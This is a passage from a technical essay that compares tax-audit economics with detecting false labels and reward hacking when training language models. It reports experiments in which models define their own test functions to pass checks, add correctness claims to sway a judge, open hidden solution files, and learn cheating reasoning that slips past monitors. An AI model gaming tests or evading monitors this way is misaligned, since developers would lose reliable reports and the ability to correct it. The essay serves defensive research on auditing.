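In a typical year of the 1980s, 5% to 6% of filers claimed fewer dependents than the year before, mostly for ordinary reasons such as a child growing up. In 1987, about 8% did. If the usual rate had continued, it would leave roughly a third of that year's decreases unexplained, and the most likely explanation for those is false claims.

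Some honest parents may have failed to get a number in time, in which case they would have listed the child again a year or two later. But filers who lost a dependent in 1987 were not especially likely to gain one in the following years, so delay cannot explain much of the drop.

The requirement to give a number for each dependent worked with very little checking. In the first years, the tax authority checked only about 3% of the numbers against its computer records. A taxpayer who wanted to keep a false dependent had to invent a number or misuse a real one, a more specific lie than adding a name. When France began to require receipts for charitable gifts, reported gifts fell by 75%, though some of the drop may have come from real gifts that lacked receipts.

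Far more filers passed up the tax savings from falsely claiming an extra dependent than took them, even though they were unlikely to be caught. Some taxpayers keep giving up money year after year to stay honest, whereas rewarding a model for false labels gradually weakens its initial tendency to avoid them.

### Comparing two checkpoints

The Chinese and American cases both rely on comparing a change in labels with another measure. A real increase in research should not reduce office costs, and a real drop in dependents should mean fewer children. When the other measure doesn't match what a real change would produce, some of the change in labels is relabeling.

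A developer can make this comparison with two checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Both copies answer the same questions, and the developer measures how often each uses the label and how often its answers show the outcome that the label should predict. For the "checked" tag, one such outcome is accuracy. Let $\Delta\ell$ be the increase in the share of tagged answers, $g$ the gain in accuracy from a real recheck, and $\Delta y$ the increase in accuracy that came with the tag. The real part of the increase in tags is then

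$$\frac{\Delta y}{g\,\Delta\ell}$$

To measure $g$, the developer can have the earlier checkpoint answer each question with and without an instruction to recheck. Comparing its tagged answers with its untagged ones would not work, because the checkpoint may have tagged mostly easy questions. Chen and colleagues faced the same problem with companies that chose to qualify.

As in Africa and Ting's comparison, the developer also needs a second run from the same checkpoint, without the bonus for the tag. In this invented example, a real recheck raises accuracy by 6 percentage points.

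| | Earlier checkpoint | Later, with the bonus | Later, without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers tagged "checked" | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 60.0% | 65.2% | 64.0% |

If every new tag were true, the 80-point increase would have raised accuracy by 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 points. Accuracy rose by 5.2 points, but the second run shows that 4 of those would have come anyway. The remaining 1.2 points are a quarter of the expected gain, so about three-quarters of the new tags are probably false. Without the second run, the developer would conclude that all the new tags were true.

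For reasoning modes, the natural outcome to measure is answer length. Suppose thinking answers average 10,000 tokens at the earlier checkpoint and non-thinking answers average 1,000. If the share declared non-thinking then rises from 10% to 50%, the average answer should become 3,600 tokens shorter. If it becomes only 600 tokens shorter, about a sixth of the declared change is real. This version is closer to the Chinese case, since hidden reasoning still adds to the token count under either label. A length penalty would confound the comparison because it can shorten answers in both modes.

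Honest labels can also look false for other reasons. The earlier model may have rechecked many answers without writing the tag, just as some Chinese companies may have recorded research as office costs. Training could then teach it to tag rechecks it was already doing, which would increase the number of tags without improving accuracy. Ruling this out requires reading a sample of untagged answers from the earlier checkpoint. The later model's rechecks may also be real but less useful than the ones used to determine $g$, perhaps because it now gets most of the easily corrected problems right the first time. Repeating the instruction test on the later checkpoint without the bonus would show whether $g$ has fallen.

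The bonus can also lower accuracy by competing with the reward for correct answers. In that case, real rechecking might have improved the answers while other skills got worse, so the calculation would overstate relabeling.

Measuring small differences in accuracy takes a lot of data. With one answer to each of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference between the two later checkpoints is about 2.1 percentage points, larger than the 1.2-point difference in the example. With 20,000 questions, it is about 0.5 points. Even then, the comparison estimates how many labels are false but doesn't identify which ones.

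## Auditing declared labels during training

An audit checks individual answers during training, whereas a comparison of two checkpoints does not. The developer can therefore penalize a false label or withdraw its bonus.

### How often an audit must succeed

Suppose a false label earns a bonus $b$ if nobody catches it. An audit catches it with probability $q$, and the answer then loses the bonus and pays a penalty $F$. The expected gain from the false label is $(1-q)b - qF$, so honesty pays at least as well when

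$$q \ge \frac{b}{b+F}$$

With a bonus of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.5, the audit must catch half of all false labels. A penalty of 4.5 lowers this to 10%, and one of 49.5 to 1%. If the answer loses only the bonus, $F$ is zero and the audit must catch every false label. The same formula gives the 71% calculated earlier for the 40% penalty in American tax law, with a saving of $100 and a penalty of $40.

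Audits also reject some true labels. If this happens with probability $a$, giving a true label raises the expected reward only when $a < b/(b+F)$, where $b$ is the bonus and $F$ is the penalty. A larger penalty therefore requires a lower false-alarm rate. At the 2% false-alarm rate of Sanayei and colleagues' verifier, a penalty of more than 49 times the bonus would make giving a true label reduce the expected reward.

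One reason to combine rare audits with large penalties is that checking more answers takes more computation, while raising a penalty doesn't. Economists have long made the same argument about tax. In Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo's 1972 model, hiding income is like making a risky investment, because the authorities may discover the income and charge more than the original tax. A government can therefore audit less and fine more without making evasion more attractive. Rablen describes this model as little more than an application of Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of law enforcement, which weighs the size of fines against the probability of detection.

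### Why larger penalties stop helping under GRPO

GRPO undermines this trade-off because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which a large penalty also raises. The figures below are calculated, not measured in a training run, for eight correct answers to one question, four with a false "checked" tag and four with no tag. The calculation assumes that an audit catches each false tag independently with probability $q$ and that the penalty is large enough to make the bonus negligible.

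| False tags caught | Advantage, caught | Advantage, false but not caught | Advantage, untagged | Average over the four false tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| 1 | −2.65 | +0.38 | +0.38 | −0.38 |
| 2 | −1.73 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| 3 | −1.29 | +0.77 | +0.77 | −0.77 |
| 4 | −1.00 | none | +1.00 | −1.00 |

No penalty, however large, can push the averages in the last column any lower. The audit has to offset the groups in which it catches nothing, where every false tag gets the full +1. Weighting each row by its probability, the average advantage of a false tag reaches zero when

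$$(1-q)^4 = 0.378\cdot 4q(1-q)^3 + 0.577\cdot 6q^2(1-q)^2 + 0.775\cdot 4q^3(1-q) + q^4$$

The solution is $q \approx 0.248$, so training discourages false tags only if the audit catches more than about a quarter of them. With a 1% chance of being caught, a false tag still has an average advantage of about +0.95.

| Penalty | Must be caught, without dividing by the standard deviation | Must be caught under GRPO |
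|---|---|---|
| Equal to the bonus | 50% | 50% |
| 9 times the bonus | 10% | 28% |
| 99 times the bonus | 1% | 25% |
| Unlimited | almost none | 24.8% |

The threshold is higher when false tags are rare. If only one of the eight answers has a false tag, its advantage is +2.65 when the audit misses it and −2.65 when the audit catches it, whatever the size of the penalty, so the audit must catch half of these tags. The threshold is also half if the developer audits whole questions and catches every false tag in them, because false tags get an advantage of −1 in audited groups and +1 in the rest.

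When correctness also varies within the group, a false tag gains less, so a lower catch rate is enough to deter it. In the earlier mixed group of eight, with a bonus of 0.5 and an unlimited penalty, the threshold catch rate is about 16%. But the penalty also erases the group's training signal about correctness. After one catch, the other seven answers all get an advantage of about +0.38, whether they are right or wrong.

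Leaving out the division restores the original condition, but a very large penalty then produces a very large update. Training software usually scales down such updates, which also weakens everything else learned from the same batch. It is safer to give the bonus only to answers that have passed an audit. Unaudited labels then receive no bonus, so even rare audits favor true labels over false ones, provided the audits are accurate. However, the model gets fewer rewarded examples of true labels.

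The required detection rate also depends on how much reward an honest answer earns. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, describes an experiment in which a checker wrongly accepted arithmetic answers that contained a trigger word. With the word "python" as the trigger, accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. The model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because honest answers to these problems were usually right and so earned more. On problems the model could not solve, the same trigger would still have earned more than an honest answer.

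### Records that the taxpayer does not write

American employers send the tax authority their own records of employees' wages, which it can compare with the employees' returns. This third-party reporting raises $q$ for every wage earner without inspector visits.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, measured the importance of third-party reporting in Denmark. The tax authority selected more than 40,000 people, thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The working-paper version puts the evasion rate at 0.3% for income reported by a third party and 37% for income reported only by the taxpayer. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so by these figures the remaining 5% accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the evasion.

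The following year the authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people from both groups. Kleven and colleagues found that the letters raised self-reported income, and that a higher stated probability of an audit had a larger effect. Training has no equivalent to such a threat, because it can penalize only what a model has already written. This is another reason why rare, severe penalties are better suited to taxpayers than to models.

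The latest American figures show a similar gap. According to Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, taxpayers report wages with 99% accuracy, but the net misreporting rate is about 55% for income with little or no outside reporting, such as some business and rental income. CRFB's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022* attributes 47% of the tax lost through individuals' underreporting to income with little or no outside reporting. These figures are projections for 2022 based on audits of 2014–2016 returns. The IRS has delayed the update due in fall 2025.

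Both countries' rates compare different kinds of income, so third-party reporting may not explain the whole gap. American employers also withhold tax from wages, and people who run their own businesses may differ from employees in other ways. Even so, NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010) reports the Danish conclusion that low evasion has more to do with third-party reporting than with moral reluctance to cheat.

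For a language model, the equivalent of a wage record is a log that the model does not write. Software can compare "all tests pass" with the output of the test program, a list of consulted sources with the search log, and a claim of brevity with the token count. These comparisons take little computation, so a developer can run them on every answer. Nothing outside the text records whether the arithmetic model rechecked its work, but the developer could require it to recheck with a calculator that keeps a log. That log would be worthless if the model could edit it, and it would not show whether the model ran a calculation to check its work or only to create an entry.

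### True answers on a few prompts

Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested how much outside information a judge needs in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics and used the same model, with its current weights, as the judge. The judge read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as when training on the true answers.

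When training continued much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had begun to repeat its final answer and to add claims of correctness addressed to the judge, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four different judge models did not prevent the collapse, because the model learned phrases that most of them accepted.

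Rentschler and Roberts then gave the judge the true answer on a random 10% of prompts, and accuracy stayed stable. At 1%, or about one prompt per batch of 96, accuracy declined slightly but did not collapse. They suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's standard of correctness.

The form of the reward may matter as much. The method does not divide by the standard deviation, so a severe loss on a few prompts is not scaled down. Suppose the judge gives an honest answer a 90% probability of "Yes" on every prompt, and gives a wrong answer with a stock phrase 99% when it lacks the true answer. The wrong answer then earns 0.095 more reward on each prompt where the judge lacks the true answer. If the judge has true answers for 10% of prompts, this advantage disappears on average when its probability of "Yes" on those prompts falls to 38%. If it has them for only 1%, the probability must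 fall to about 0.007%. A logarithmic reward allows losses that large, but if the judge is less certain that the answer is wrong, the stock phrase still earns more reward on average.

With GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, auditing 1% would probably not have been enough. All the answers in a group respond to the same prompt, so the audit covers whole questions, for which the calculated threshold is 50%. The experiment used one dataset with short numerical answers, and the audit requires some prompts whose answers the developer already knows.

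### Penalizing or discarding flagged answers

A developer who catches a false label can penalize the answer or screen it out, which means discarding it so that it doesn't affect the update. Screening can't penalize an honest answer by mistake, but it removes only the screened answer's gain, so $F$ is zero in the audit condition.

In the group of eight with four false tags, suppose the audit catches three and discards those answers. The remaining falsely tagged answer is now one of five and has an advantage of +2. The four had a combined advantage of +4 before the audit, so discarding three-quarters of them only halves the total. Training still favors false tags as long as one remains in a group with honest answers that earn less.

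A coding experiment with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model compared the two methods. The prompt named the function that would test the model's solution, but a loophole let the model define that function itself. A wrong solution could therefore pass if the model gave the test's name, as a false label, to a function that tested nothing. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 steps of GRPO, it did this instead of giving a correct solution 79% of the time.

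The researchers then added monitors that flagged such answers, with three runs for each setup:

- With a perfect monitor, penalties kept the rate of hacking near 0%, and screening kept it at 0.9%.
- A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was about 80% accurate during training. No run with penalties learned the trick, but one run with screening did.
- A judge model was only about 50% accurate but caught 85% to 95% of the hacks. Penalties still gave protection, while two of the three screening runs learned the trick.

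Penalties also discouraged honest solutions when monitors were inaccurate. At equal monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved about 2 percentage points more problems than models trained with penalties.

One run with penalties failed even though its monitor was right 90% of the time. A solution that passed earned 3 points plus 0.5 for its format, and the penalty was 3 points. A caught hack therefore earned 0.5, the same as an honest failure, and an uncaught one earned 3.5. Hacks earned 0.8 on average, so on problems the model could not solve, hacking still earned more than failing honestly. In the audit condition, $b$ is 3 and $F$ is zero, so detection would have to be perfect. A penalty of 4 points would have raised $F$ to 1 and lowered the required detection rate to 75%, but it would also have punished wrongly flagged solutions more.

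In the runs where hacking spread, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from start to finish. In one of these runs, the answers grew much longer, and the judge was worse at spotting hacks in long answers. Hacking spread in too few runs to establish that the model had learned to evade the monitors.

Some of the cheating behavior may also remain even when screening catches every cheating solution. In the coding experiment, the model kept writing its own test functions alongside correct solutions, and the monitor did not flag them. In a separate experiment, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding tasks with one wrong test and a system prompt that encouraged it to pass every test by any means. They removed all solutions that passed every test, including the wrong one, checked many of the remaining solutions by hand, and fine-tuned the model on what was left, without the system prompt.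 The model then cheated more than before on similar tasks.

The likely cause is the reasoning in the retained examples. Half of them mentioned the tests, and about a third stated an intention to pass them, even though the final code contained no cheating. Training on the same kind of examples with the original system prompt reduced cheating, so the effect depended on changing the prompt. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning on only 146 examples, and it lowered cheating in two larger models that had cheated often at the start. Still, the result shows that filtering on outcomes can let through reasoning that leads to cheating.

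### Checking the auditor before training

An audit also fails if the auditor gives too much credit. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, call a verifier optimistic if its scores average above the true reward. To measure this exactly, they had a 4-billion-parameter model explain the decisions of access-control programs. Each program allows or blocks a request based on ten features, and software can compute which features determined the decision. When the model cites a feature, it declares that the feature mattered.

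One optimistic verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Citing extra features never lowered this score, so the model learned to cite seven or eight features when only about three mattered. The verifier's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.87.

This exploit was detectable before training. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote test explanations with known faults and measured each verifier's selection error, which is how often it preferred the worse of two explanations. The verifier that ignored extra features had a selection error of 21%. A verifier that checked only the decision had an error of 50%, no better than chance. It soon gave every answer full marks, so the model learned nothing from most training steps. A judge model had an error of 9% and scored slightly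 too low on average. Training with it reached 0.865, about as good as training with the exact score.

For the same selection error, optimistic verifiers did about 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones. An optimistic verifier rewards a fault that the model can learn to produce, while a pessimistic one mostly withholds credit for good work. Optimistic verifiers also did more damage in a second implementation, but the size of the difference was uncertain, and the padding exploit did much less damage there. This is a reason for label audits to withhold the bonus when the auditor finds no evidence either way.

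### Removing and swapping labels

A developer can measure how much a reward depends on a label without training anything. The simplest test is to delete the label from finished answers and grade them again. If the average score falls from 0.80 to 0.72, the label added 0.08. GRPO divides by the spread of scores for the same question, so that 0.08 matters more when those scores normally differ little.

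A fixed tag is easy to delete, but a claim of compliance can take any wording, so a program that searches for known phrases will miss some claims. Regrading without credit for bare claims, as in the RubricHub experiment, covers more wordings but depends on the judge to recognize them. Rephrasing the whole answer tests for any reward that depends on style. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a model lost 43% of the reward it had gained from training when its answers were rephrased. None of these tests would catch an answer that earns credit for content it neither contains nor claims to contain.

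Removing the label shows what it is worth on average, but a label can deserve its bonus when it is true. A swap test separates the two cases. The developer collects some answers that contain the behavior and some that do not, then grades each with and without the label. These figures are invented:

| Answer | Reward with the tag | Reward without the tag | Effect of the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a recheck | 1.10 | 0.80 | +0.30 |
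| Contains no recheck | 0.75 | 0.50 | +0.25 |

This reward favors rechecking, but a false tag earns only 0.05 less than a true one, so the bonus of 0.30 is far too large. With a sound reward, the last figure would be zero or negative.

The test would have exposed the flaw in AutoThink's basic rewards before the first update, because a correct answer with long reasoning earns twice the reward when it is relabeled as non-thinking. Under TNT's rewards, the same change lowers the reward if the answer exceeds the cap.

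A swap test requires someone to sort the answers by behavior first, which may be the hard part. The result also applies only to the answers tested. As training changes the model, the judge scores different answers and may make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. The developer should therefore repeat the test on new answers throughout training.

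### Planting known exploits

Another approach is to plant an exploit in the environment and have software detect with certainty whether the model uses it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) hid a file with the solution in text games or left a bug in the game's code. Any use of the exploit triggers a flag, so no judge has to interpret the model's behavior. Across all the exploits, twelve models cheated in 17% of their trials on average. In further tests, most models cheated more on harder games.

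Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the method to 89 practical computing tasks. They put each task's solution and tests in a directory named "admin" and recorded every access. With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened these files in 34.5% of tasks. The rate fell to 15.9% when the prompt asked the model to avoid unintended solutions, and to zero when the prompt prohibited reading solutions or tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 47.7% to 59.8% with the general warning, and the model still opened the files in 16.3% of tasks when told not to read that directory.

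A flag proves that the model opened a file, but not that it meant to deceive anyone. The notice in the directory described the files but did not prohibit using them. In one case, Claude Opus 5 stated in its final report that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them.

The method also detects only planted exploits, so its rates are lower bounds. Results for one exploit are a poor guide to results for others. Of the four models that Roth, Bercovich and Efroni compared, GLM-5.2 used the planted files most often but was the least likely to cheat on another benchmark, where cheating meant writing special cases for contradictory tests.

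Developers can audit declared labels by making the labeled behavior impossible on some prompts. If the arithmetic model must recheck its answers with a calculator, the calculator could return an error on a random 2% of questions, so that any claim of a successful recheck would be false. If 120 of 400 such answers carry the "checked" tag, the model labels falsely about 30% of the time when it cannot check. This rate might differ when checking is possible but laborious. If the reward penalizes false tags on these questions, the model may learn to omit the tag only after an error message, so the developer needs other planted cases that never affect the reward.
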